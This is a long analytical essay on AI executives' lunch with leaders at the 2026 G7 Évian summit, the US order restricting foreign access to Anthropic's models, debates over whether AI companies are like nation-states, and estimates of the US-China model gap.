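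After the lunch, OpenAI's Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea of a forum and that the United States would lead the process. He said agreed standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to the most capable models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such standards, because if governments agreed on how to test a model, the US government would have less reason to stop foreigners from using it, and OpenAI could go on selling to them.

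Hassabis wanted something similar and was more explicit about who should run it, calling for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. He said everyone had been talking about one. He also predicted that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity refers to the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes the world beyond recognition. Axios reported these remarks without naming its source. The quotations are long and conversational, so someone probably had a recording or good notes.

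Less is known about Amodei's speech. Axios quotes him as telling the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the rollout of advanced AI. Most other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, whose reporting is summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Two of them said that Amodei and Hassabis had both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. One of the two said Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models and on a trade in chips and other critical components that excluded China. He reportedly also wanted them to deal jointly with the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Anthropic declined to comment, and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond.

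Amodei asked the US government to lead, five days after it had forced his company to switch off its two best models. The request is consistent with his position, because he had objected only to how the government used its power. However, the details of the request come from one anonymous person.

All three men wanted common standards, and Axios wrote that all three urged the West to keep democracies ahead in AI. They seem to have differed over how widely to share the technology. Amodei's coalition would have shut China out of the chip trade, while Altman spoke of benefits for "everyone on Earth". But Altman made those benefits conditional on guardrails and, at least in the published excerpts, did not say whether China would get the most capable models. The disagreement may therefore have been smaller than their language suggests.

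Mensch is the easiest of the four to source because he spoke to POLITICO by telephone under his own name. He said he had stressed at the lunch that it was important to keep supply chains interdependent because this would keep the new global economy stable. On the telephone he was blunter about the American proposals, warning that one way to become "unassailable" in other countries is "by owning the standards and enforcing them", and that American companies tend to offer to set standards at home and then export them.

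Mistral competes with those companies, so Mensch had an obvious interest in raising the objection, but it is still a serious one. Most of the West's leading laboratories are American, and a US-led body might well judge everyone else's models by tests that those laboratories had helped to design. The published version of Altman's speech contains no answer to this. A forum in which governments had equal votes might meet the objection, but nobody is on record as having proposed voting rules at the lunch.

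The heads of two other smaller companies were more relaxed. Gomez told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". He had urged the leaders to make sure that democracies produced both the most capable AI and the second most capable, instead of leaving second place to China. Victor Riparbelli of Britain's Synthesia told POLITICO that standards would probably have the most impact and were the most realistic thing to agree on.

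### How the leaders responded

China came up several times during the lunch, according to one participant's notes obtained by POLITICO. When POLITICO asked Mensch whether anyone had raised the order against Anthropic, he said that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and that the group had approached it through the subject of supply chains.

Macron gave a rather different impression at his press conference. According to WOKV, a reporter asked whether France and the others had pressed Trump to allow access to Anthropic's latest models, and Macron replied that he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Both accounts can be true if Macron spoke in general terms at the lunch or made his plea to Trump at another time. In public he welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist".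 He also said the reaction was bad for American business, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

Trump told the group about his uncle, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and digressed to the ceasefire with Iran, two people present told POLITICO. Afterwards he called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI would be "the biggest thing ever" and that the administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine". None of these reports describes him agreeing that the United States would lead a standards forum, which Altman and Hassabis had each described differently. This is a large gap in the accounts of a consensus, because the United States could hardly lead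 the forum without its president's consent.

Carney was reportedly keener. One of CNBC's two sources and a third person said he agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, which The Next Web presented in a headline as Canada saying yes. The OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair and which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Canadian government's summary (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the participants discussed a "robust, coordinated approach" to the risks of AI, and Carney spoke about online safety, opportunities for workers and businesses, and "building AI sovereignty". The summary mentions neither American leadership nor a forum, though Carney may have discussed both.

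Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, kept to the mild line the Commission had taken since the order. According to Stargardter, she told the lunch that both sides would gain if the EU used the best AI models, and she praised American efforts to make companies release powerful new ones responsibly. Takaichi talked mainly about Japan. By her ministry's account, she recalled the Hiroshima AI Process, promised investment in "trustworthy AI" that would draw on Japanese factories' know-how, and mentioned plans to host an AI summit. She also raised the serious risks of frontier models and child safety.

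### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders adopted nine statements at Évian. Macron read out the titles, which covered subjects such as cancer, Ebola, drug trafficking and critical minerals. None was devoted to AI. The text on frontier models is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), between a passage on international financial institutions and a section on trade and savings imbalances.

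In that paragraph the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and potential risks, including in finance, with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, while considering its implications for productivity and jobs. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported the statement.

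Stargardter wrote that the leaders would task officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but the leaders themselves used a weaker verb. They set no deadline for the discussions, no test for models to pass and no obligations for companies. They also left out the standards forum and the trusted partners scheme, a plan to give chosen countries or companies access to restricted American models, although they had discussed both at the summit.

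They were somewhat more direct with companies about children. In a joint statement quoted by Leroux and colleagues, they asked technology firms "to develop and apply technology and systems" that would give young users safe and age-appropriate experiences online.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, rates the results more highly. Bitter counts a smaller share of digital commitments than at the 2025 summit, where they made up 47% of the total, but argues that Évian more than compensated in substance. As evidence, Bitter quotes the leaders' agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. The quotation is not from the growth statement, and Bitter does not say which declaration it comes from. It is the closest the leaders came in writing to what Altman and Hassabis proposed, but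 it endorses common standards without setting up a body to write them. The other passage Bitter quotes is the one about sharing information "as appropriate".

The executives cannot have had much influence on the nine texts over lunch, because officials had been negotiating them for months and Macron announced them all soon after the meal.

Macron described a bigger agreement than the leaders had written down. He told reporters that democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" on the risks of AI, to set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", he said, adding that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He was probably right about the mood in the room, since Gomez and Lehane described it similarly. But the agreement was oral, the account of it came from the host, and the plan had no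 written text. The Next Web noted that the lunch had produced no binding commitments and that several accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation.

### How many leaders did Altman meet?

Axios reported that Altman held bilateral meetings "with many of the heads of state" and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies as dependable partners. If true, this matters more than the seating. But Axios gave no number or source, and Macron was the only leader it named as having such a meeting. Only Altman, the leaders or their staffs could have disclosed what he heard in private. OpenAI seems the most likely source, since it was briefing reporters that day.

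There is good evidence that Macron gave three executives a kind of treatment that hosts usually keep for leaders. According to Axios, Altman, Amodei and Wang each posed with him in front of the French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported separately that Macron had discussed options with Amodei and was planning bilateral meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta. The staging fell short of a normal bilateral in one respect, since Axios mentions only the French flag.

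Macron also had a practical reason to see Amodei, whose company made the models that Europe had just lost access to. He does not seem to have chosen whom to meet by how their companies ranked in AI, since Wang of Meta got an appointment and a photograph with him, while the reports mention neither for Hassabis.

Axios had not mentioned Kenya's president, William Ruto, but he wrote on X that he had "held discussions" with Altman on the margins of the summit (The Standard, 2026). He said they had discussed making Nairobi the home of Eastern Africa's first OpenAI Academy, a training programme. TechCabal's *What Ruto’s meeting with Sam Altman tells us about Kenya’s AI ambitions* (2026) noted that Ruto had announced no agreement, sum of money or timetable, and complained that Kenya "celebrates conversations as though they were investments".

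Macron and Ruto are both heads of state, so the plural in Axios' sentence is correct, but Axios is the only source for "many". The Canadian government's list of Carney's bilaterals includes Germany, India, Italy, South Korea, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, but no company. Carney also told reporters that Trump's only scheduled bilaterals were with Macron and Modi, according to paNOW's *Carney says he had several talks with Trump during G7* (2026). The longer list that the G7 Research Group published before the summit included no executives either.

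Reports of Modi's meetings don't show whether he met executives on 17 June, the day of their session. News On AIR's *PM Modi holds extensive bilateral engagements with global leaders at G7 Summit* (2026) and ANI's *PM Modi holds bilateral talks with Kenya, Japan, Egypt and South Korea* (2026) describe meetings with other leaders and none with executives, but they cover 16 June. The Canadian list includes no meetings with executives either, but that doesn't prove there were none. Governments have more reason to publicise a meeting with a president than a short one with an executive, and some leaders may not have wanted to be seen asking an American company for help.

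Some of the uncertainty may come from different uses of the word "bilateral". Carney had several informal conversations with Trump in Évian and did not count them as an official meeting. News On AIR, India's public radio news service, listed bilateral meetings with three leaders and then said that Modi had also "met" several others, including Ruto and el-Sisi. ANI called those encounters bilateral as well. Axios says that people swarmed around Altman as he came into the room, and ANI's broader usage could cover many of those encounters too.

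## The claim that AI companies had become like nation-states

Three days after the lunch, Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, wrote that the AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". Most of Allen's article describes the scene at Évian, and the argument itself takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The hosts seated the executives among the leaders and treated them as the leaders' peers.
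2. The executives' companies are creating the infrastructure that the world's economy and security will depend on.
3. Therefore, the companies are the equivalent of nation-states.

The conclusion needs a further assumption. Allen might have meant that anyone leaders treat as a peer must lead something like a state, or that a company becomes like a state once governments cannot do without its products. Allen defended neither idea. That is forgivable in a short news column, but a good deal of other commentary on Évian relied on one or the other.

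### What a seat at the table can prove

The evidence that the hosts treated the executives as leaders is mixed. The seating fits a simple rule of alternation, while Macron's photographs in front of the flag look more deliberate. Even if Macron did mean to honour his guests as equals, that would show whom he wanted to please rather than what kind of organisation OpenAI is.

For decades, the G7 has seated people who do not lead states. The EU's two presidents attend its summits, and hardly anyone concludes from this that the EU is a country. A country can also be left out. France invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened to boycott the summit if South Africa came, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Sarvam, an Indian start-up, had someone at the lunch, while South Africa, which has more than 60 million people,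 did not.

Under Article 3 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between governments in the Americas, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states. Some lawyers think recognition is part of what creates a state, but they mean a government's deliberate decision to accept a new country, and no government made that decision about OpenAI.

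The photographs are better evidence of what Macron needed than of AI companies having become like nation-states. He needed access to Anthropic's models from Amodei, and might have given the head of a gas company the same seat during a gas shortage.

### Being needed and being sovereign

Allen's claim about infrastructure is stronger, at least as a forecast. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the country exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *The AI Balance of Power* by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is so large that this doesn't matter much. Governments are not used to being outspent, because public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear power, space flight and the internet. Segal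 adds that the people who understand the newest models' strengths and weaknesses mostly work in the AI laboratories, which he calls "indispensable partners for states".

People also compare companies' market values with countries' gross domestic product (GDP). This is misleading because a company's market value is roughly what investors will pay for all its future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year. Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, more than the GDP of several countries, according to EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return*, an essay on the European University Institute's blog. Of the five, only Alphabet had anyone at the lunch.

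A company is sovereign only if it has the final say over what happens somewhere, however large or useful it is. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so every country with ambitions in AI depends on it. But the Dutch government still decides whether ASML may ship those machines to China.

Allen described the conflict between Trump and Anthropic as a small test run for later battles between governments and companies. If so, the result doesn't support the comparison with states. Anthropic switched off its two best models on the evening it received Lutnick's letter. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it went to American courts and relied on its rights under the American constitution. A country treated this way might have recalled its ambassador. Axios itself had observed on the day of the lunch that US policy decisions increasingly determine who around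 the world can use the most advanced models, which fits the facts better than Allen's comparison.

The best argument that a company can gain something like sovereignty by being needed comes from the Pentagon's side of that dispute. Tsiporah Fried makes this argument in *Who Governs the Machine?*, written for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank. If armed forces depend on a model, a supplier that can suspend it during a crisis holds some of the authority that normally belongs to elected politicians and military commanders. The supplier's conditions are also less clear than they look, because somebody has to decide what counts as a weapon, or when a human is meaningfully "in the loop". Fried notes that democracies usually assign such judgments to legislatures, courts and military authorities. With several suppliers, an operation might satisfy one company's rules and break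 another's. Fried therefore asks whether a private corporation should have "a de facto veto over state action".

This power would be real but narrow. A company that won't let its model guide a weapon stops the government from using that model, but has no authority over what the government does with another supplier's. Its refusal matters only until the government finds an adequate substitute. That could take long enough to hurt the government, since Segal notes that the US military was using Claude in its operations against Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk.

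Fried also quotes Pope Leo XIV, who wrote about the same problem in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 letter to the Catholic Church on AI. The Pope agreed with Allen about the scale of the companies' power, writing that private parties now have more resources and capacity to intervene than many governments. But he wanted to discredit the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", and Allen's argument depends on something very close to that assumption.

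### Applying the legal definition of a state

Under the most widely used definition, in Article 1 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Allen was presumably not making a legal claim, but the definition is useful because the companies come much closer to meeting some parts of it than others.

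AI companies have no permanent population. OpenAI has an enormous number of users, but they can easily close their accounts, and many people use both ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody is born into a company, and employees can resign without its permission.

AI companies have no territory of their own, although their data centres occupy a growing amount of land. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene is subject to Texas and US federal law, and every other data centre is subject to the law of the country it is in. A company could put its computers on a ship or in orbit, but ships and spacecraft also come under the jurisdiction of the states that register them.

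It is less clear whether the laboratories have something like a government. They write rules about what their users may ask for, enforce them and sometimes hear appeals, and these rules probably affect more people than many countries' laws do. But a laboratory's heaviest penalty is closing an account. It can't tax its users, imprison them or stop them from going to a competitor.

The companies look most like states in their dealings with governments. Altman discussed a training academy with Kenya's president, OpenAI has a chief global affairs officer, and Denmark has had an ambassador to the industry since 2017. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in 2021, in a passage quoted by The Week, that technology companies "maintain foreign relations". But FIFA, football's governing body, also does this when it negotiates with governments over tax and security before every World Cup. International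 lawyers have a more demanding capacity in mind. A state can bind itself by treaty without permission from a higher authority, whereas in June Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before foreigners could use Fable. The companies therefore fail this part of the definition too, because they don't have the final say over access to their models, the issue that most worried the other governments at Évian.

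### The technopolar argument and its critics

Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, had made a fuller case for Allen's conclusion five years earlier. In "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, he argued that a few technology companies had begun to rival states for geopolitical influence. He summarised it for a general audience in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*. His main example was how companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. According to Bremmer, they could do this because they control digital space, where they write the rules and states have limited power.

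Bremmer answered the objection that powerful companies are nothing new by saying that the East India Company, Exxon and the German chemical group IG Farben had worked in physical space and through governments, which remained at least nominally in charge. This understates the East India Company's power. It had an army, collected taxes and ruled much of India, so it met the Montevideo definition far better than any AI company does. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion that the company could not handle alone.

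Bremmer conceded that corporations exist because states' laws allow them to, and that the servers, money and people behind cyberspace are all on some state's territory. States therefore "do have levers", he wrote, and whether they use them is a political choice.

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, based a reply on those powers in the magazine Foreign Policy that November. In the extract published in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), Walt argued that companies owe even their limited liability and legal personhood to governments. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. States also control the legitimate use of force. Walt added that people turn to the government in an emergency rather than call Tim Cook, the head of Apple.

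The remark about emergencies now looks weaker than the rest. Governments do call companies when a serious software vulnerability appears, and in 2026 AI laboratories had the best tools for finding such vulnerabilities. But the case of Huawei's chips is an almost exact precedent for the order against Anthropic. In both cases, the US government used export controls to decide what American technology foreigners could have, and the companies that wanted to sell it had to stop.

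Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, was harsher about Bremmer's idea. In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, he wrote in 2022 that treating technology companies as states with unchecked influence was "bonkers". Washington had just announced new limits on chip sales to China, even though they hurt American companies such as Apple and Intel. The Chinese government would reportedly rather have let TikTok shut down than let an American company buy its algorithm. Marxists talk about the state's dependence on capital, but Drezner argued that capital also depends on the state. He added that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had drawn attention to the power of multinational companies half a century earlier, and that decades of research had then failed to show that world politics had been transformed.

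Some of Drezner's other evidence was weak. He pointed to Meta's falling share price and Elon Musk's troubles at Twitter, but one bad year doesn't show a structural limit on power. Meta recovered. Bremmer recounted in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office in 2024 and then received sweeping authority inside the federal government.

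Bremmer wrote that piece in 2025 to accompany a second Foreign Affairs essay, "The Technopolar Paradox". By then he had changed his argument considerably. He thought governments had fought back with export bans, subsidies and blacklists, which had hurt companies that relied on open markets and rewarded those close to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir. Some technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. Bremmer expected a hybrid order in which companies and government would fuse in the United States, the Communist Party would firmly control companies in China, and everyone else would be caught in between.

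He still had one very good example of a company acting like a state. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, kept Ukraine online with its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage to extend to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, Musk refused because he feared escalation. A private citizen made a military decision that a president would normally make. This is much closer to what Allen meant than a seating plan is, and nothing the AI companies did at Évian compares with it.

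The newer theory fits the summit better than the older one, but not perfectly. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead in setting rules for AI and OpenAI expected it to, which is consistent with companies and government growing together. Yet Anthropic, whose chief executive reportedly also wanted American leadership, was fighting the Pentagon in two courts. The order against Fable also contradicts Bremmer's earlier claim that no government could "move fast enough to rein them in", although Washington's quick reversal suggests that stopping a model is easier than regulating one well.

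### What the companies had to bargain with

Allen's claim is much more plausible if "equivalent of nation-states" means only that the companies hold bargaining power that governments cannot ignore. Segal says nearly the same thing, writing that their power is becoming comparable "in some respects" to that of countries. He says they might use it to set technical and safety standards before governments do, leaving regulators less room to act. They could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or the regulation of online content.

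States differ in how much leverage they have over the companies. Kenya has little to threaten OpenAI with. France and Canada have more to offer, including large markets and their own laboratories, but in June they depended on decisions in Washington as much as on the companies. The United States could give the companies orders. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) before the lunch that the two leading AI powers were the United States and China, and did not count the companies as powers. That view seems slightly too simple, since China's government directs its companies much more closely than Washington does, but it describes who could refuse whose demands better than the claim that the companies had become like nation-states.

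Several people who watched the summit said the guests were invited for what they could supply. Kirton stressed knowledge, writing the day before the lunch that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked them all by exposing weaknesses in their countries' cyber defences. The leaders' lack of expertise is a limited explanation, because they are rarely experts in what they discuss. At the same summit, for example, they adopted a statement on Ebola. Whether their officials understand the subject matters more, and British and American government testers had examined Fable before its release, although they needed the company to give them the model.

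Kirton suggested that the executives could tell Trump that the United States would not be able to protect its networks, stay ahead of China or keep its children safe without help from its G7 partners. If that was the plan, the allies valued the executives partly because Trump might listen to them. Kirton mistook the order against Anthropic, which came in a letter from Lutnick, for an executive order that banned foreign access to America's best AI in general.

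Jessica Brandt, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the executives' presence showed that governments need the companies' cooperation, if not their endorsement, according to Traders Union's *G7 summit brings AI chiefs into policy talks on sovereignty and security*. This may be the most accurate short description of the relationship. A government can ban a model without help, but it needs the company's engineers to find out what the model can do, repair its safeguards or get early warning of the next one. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department this kind of help in return for the department lifting its controls.

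Brandt also thought the voluntary commitments OpenAI had predicted before the summit might become the global standard by default, which would have given the companies considerable influence without formal authority. The leaders' paragraph on frontier models mentions no such commitments.

Behram, of the G7 Research Group, compared the executives with another guest, the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had just left OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, after 59 years. Free of its quotas, the country planned to produce five million barrels a day by 2027, and the leaders had strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Behram saw the AI companies in a similar position. Neither they nor the UAE govern a G7 economy, but the G7 can no longer deal with energy or AI without them. Behram described the group as "increasingly organized around power it does not formally hold". Until recently, the same governments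 had treated the technology companies as something to regulate, but now they were courting them.

The comparison explains the invitations well, but the UAE has more control over its sales than Anthropic had. Behram describes the UAE after its exit as "answerable to no agreement but its own", and it can choose who buys its oil. Anthropic could not sell its own models to Canadians. As Behram notes, the laboratories also need a great deal of electricity, so they may become customers of the Gulf states they sat beside.

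Some of the guests had little bargaining power over the big governments. Bitter took the range of nationalities on the guest list as a sign that the other six members wanted more technological independence from the United States. On this reading, Mensch and Gomez were there because France and Canada hoped to depend less on people like Altman. Mistral is hard to describe as the equivalent of a nation-state, because part of its appeal to the French government is that it is a French company.

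### Did the executives want to govern?

On 1 July a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took the language of sovereignty further than Allen had. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) describes the lunch as a meeting between "sovereigns of geography" and "sovereigns of intelligence", the executives whose companies control abilities that governments, businesses and citizens depend on. It argues that the executives came as indispensable partners and made their proposal "from a position analogous to a sovereign power". It interprets Altman's plea to the leaders not to cede their responsibilities as coming from someone "prepared to govern if the nations do not".

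That is a strange way to read Altman's request for governments to govern. He also told the leaders that "No single lab should be making the decisions", according to Axios. In another part of the speech, he said that people, democratic institutions and society as a whole must shape the technology's future, "not just" the companies building it, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Brookings gives no evidence that he meant the opposite.

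The other companies' record is fairly consistent with Altman's words. Anthropic continued to support a government power to block unsafe models even after the 12 June order. Chris Olah, one of its co-founders, argued at the Vatican's presentation of the Pope's letter that AI developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money influence what they build. Fried rightly treats this as a concession from inside the industry, and companies that wanted to be sovereign would have little reason to make it.

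There are still good reasons to be suspicious. Al Majalla pointed out that the largest companies can afford testing, audits and legal compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. Rules that the big laboratories helped to write could therefore protect them from competition while looking like safety measures. The laboratories also have a commercial reason to want the same rules in every market, although Brookings considers it legitimate. The Next Web concluded that the executives now wanted to shape international governance rather than resist it. All of this is lobbying, and the lobbyists had unusually good access. But companies lobby governments because governments have the power to make rules, so the lobbying is poor evidence that the companies have that power themselves.

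The commentary is more useful on what the leaders should do. It recommends accepting the executives' offer of common standards with two changes. Governments and civil society should take part in writing the standards alongside the companies, and the result should be enforceable. It also wants the standards to cover how companies behave as well as how their models perform in tests. They might, for example, have to give other developers access to computing power and submit to audits of their conduct. Purely technical standards, it warns, would solve the companies' problem and let governments look as though they had done something. (Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. Neither is likely to have enjoyed this part.)

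To show that the G7 can create such rules, the commentary gives two precedents from finance. One is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that fail to meet them risk being blacklisted and having trouble in financial markets. The other is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a different club of rich countries, created at the end of 1974 after a German bank failed. The commentary wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. After that crisis, the committee issued Basel III, a new set of rules on how much capital banks must hold.

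The mistake weakens the claim that these models come from G7 history, but the example still supports the case for enforcement. The Basel Committee has no legal power over banks. Its standards bind them because national regulators adopt the standards and punish banks that fall short. An AI standards body could work the same way, with the companies' experts helping to write the tests and governments deciding what happens to a model that fails. Few people call banks nation-states, even though they are also indispensable, politically powerful and better informed about their own risks than their regulators are.

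Executives have continued to get seats beside leaders. A later Brookings commentary mentions the new AI for Good Global Commission, which pairs chief executives with heads of state. A regular seat like that is more useful to a company than one lunch, because it lets the company comment on proposals while officials are still drafting them.

This kind of access produced little regulation at Évian. Two days after the summit, Chatham House, the London think tank, judged that the leaders had not addressed the urgent need for stronger public guardrails on AI or many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products operate on their territory. The statement on children mostly asked companies to take voluntary action.

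Chatham House attributes this to France's design of the agenda rather than to the companies' strength. France had avoided subjects on which the United States would not engage or would take a position that the others could not accept, including broad governance of digital technology, climate change and the future of world trade. The other six members might have found the executives easier to work with than Trump on digital governance, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all appeared to support closer cooperation within the G7 and fair access to AI products.

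## The July article on Western dependence on private AI

On 16 July several Indian news sites ran *AI emerges as new factor in Western alliance*, a story by the news agency IANS about a new "report" on Western governments and private AI companies. The story summarized an article that Emanuele Rossi had written for the Politeia Research Foundation. Rossi claimed that states depend on these companies, which is a more careful claim than Allen's that the companies were like states.

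The original article is hard to find online, so most readers can judge Rossi's argument only from the IANS summary, which quotes two of Rossi's sentences and paraphrases nearly everything else. Some websites then strengthened the summary's claims when they republished it. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reprints the text unchanged under a new headline that emphasises private ownership. NewKerala's *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026) reprints the same text and adds a list of key points, one of which says that AI firms joined the G7 leaders "as equals". IANS had written only that the executives "sat alongside" the leaders. Rossi's argument does not depend on how the executives were received, but IANS did report that Altman held bilateral meetings under a protocol normally associated with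 states. Macron and Ruto are the only leaders publicly named as having met him.

### From dependence to a race against time

Rossi writes that governments still have political authority, the power to regulate and control of their armed forces, but depend on "technological capabilities they often neither develop nor own". Alliances must also build shared defences out of products that private companies make and individual countries regulate. A government with jurisdiction over the best products can cut off its allies whenever it thinks its own security is at stake, as Washington had just done with Anthropic's models. The allies therefore can't predict whether they will have technology that their common defence increasingly needs. Finally, Rossi argues that the West has to keep its technological lead over China while turning it into working military capability, and that the lead may run out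 first.

The West has long relied on private companies to build most of its fighter aircraft, and many European air forces fly American ones. But an air force that has bought a jet still has it if the supplier's government turns hostile. That government can withhold spare parts and software updates, but this would take a while to ground the fleet. Anthropic's customers had only rented access to Fable, so they lost it in one evening.

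If a NATO headquarters had built its planning software around Fable, Lutnick's letter would have let the American officers there keep using it but barred their colleagues from the other 31 members. In practice, the American officers would have lost access too, as American users did in June.

These parts of the argument hold up well. The claim about China is harder to assess because it depends on how long the lead is and how quickly each side can use it.

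### Eight months, or two, or three to six

According to IANS, Rossi cited two estimates of how DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese company DeepSeek's best model in spring 2026, compared with American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that it trailed the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results showed it performing close to American models released about two months earlier.

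CAISI (2026) tested V4 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school exam marking. The chance that model *i* solves problem *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the problem's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving the five fields equal weight. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

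The gap behind that average varied widely between tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96% or 97%, at most three points behind GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On difficult hacking challenges, V4 scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. An intelligence service cares more about hacking than about competition mathematics, so the lead that matters for Rossi's argument may have been longer than eight months.

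The two-month figure needs a correction. It is CAISI's reading of the scores DeepSeek published, which looked about as good as those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's own technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was more modest. It said the model fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and suggested a delay of "approximately 3 to 6 months". CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called this broadly consistent with other estimates, which gave the United States a lead of about seven months. The American and Chinese assessments were therefore closer than the agency's summary suggests.

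The remaining disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks and may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on public ones. DeepSeek's model, which is also open, fits this pattern.

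CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricts technology exports to China, so it isn't disinterested. But it committed to a list of benchmarks before seeing the results, included two whose questions were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. For the spring of 2026, eight months seems the better estimate.

### The gap in December 2026

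Chinese companies have released much better models since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the strongest open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with publicly available closed models. The first closed model to score as well was Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier.

Counted this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, which is why it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Even that is too long for a comparison between countries, because Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A Chinese company had therefore caught up with Fable 5.1's score after 52 days. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Willison found only one American model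 ahead of Kimi at its launch.

Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that one of its smaller models beat Claude Opus 5 on a programming test, by 74.2% to 74.0%. A difference of 0.2 points means very little, and DeepSeek again chose which results to publish.

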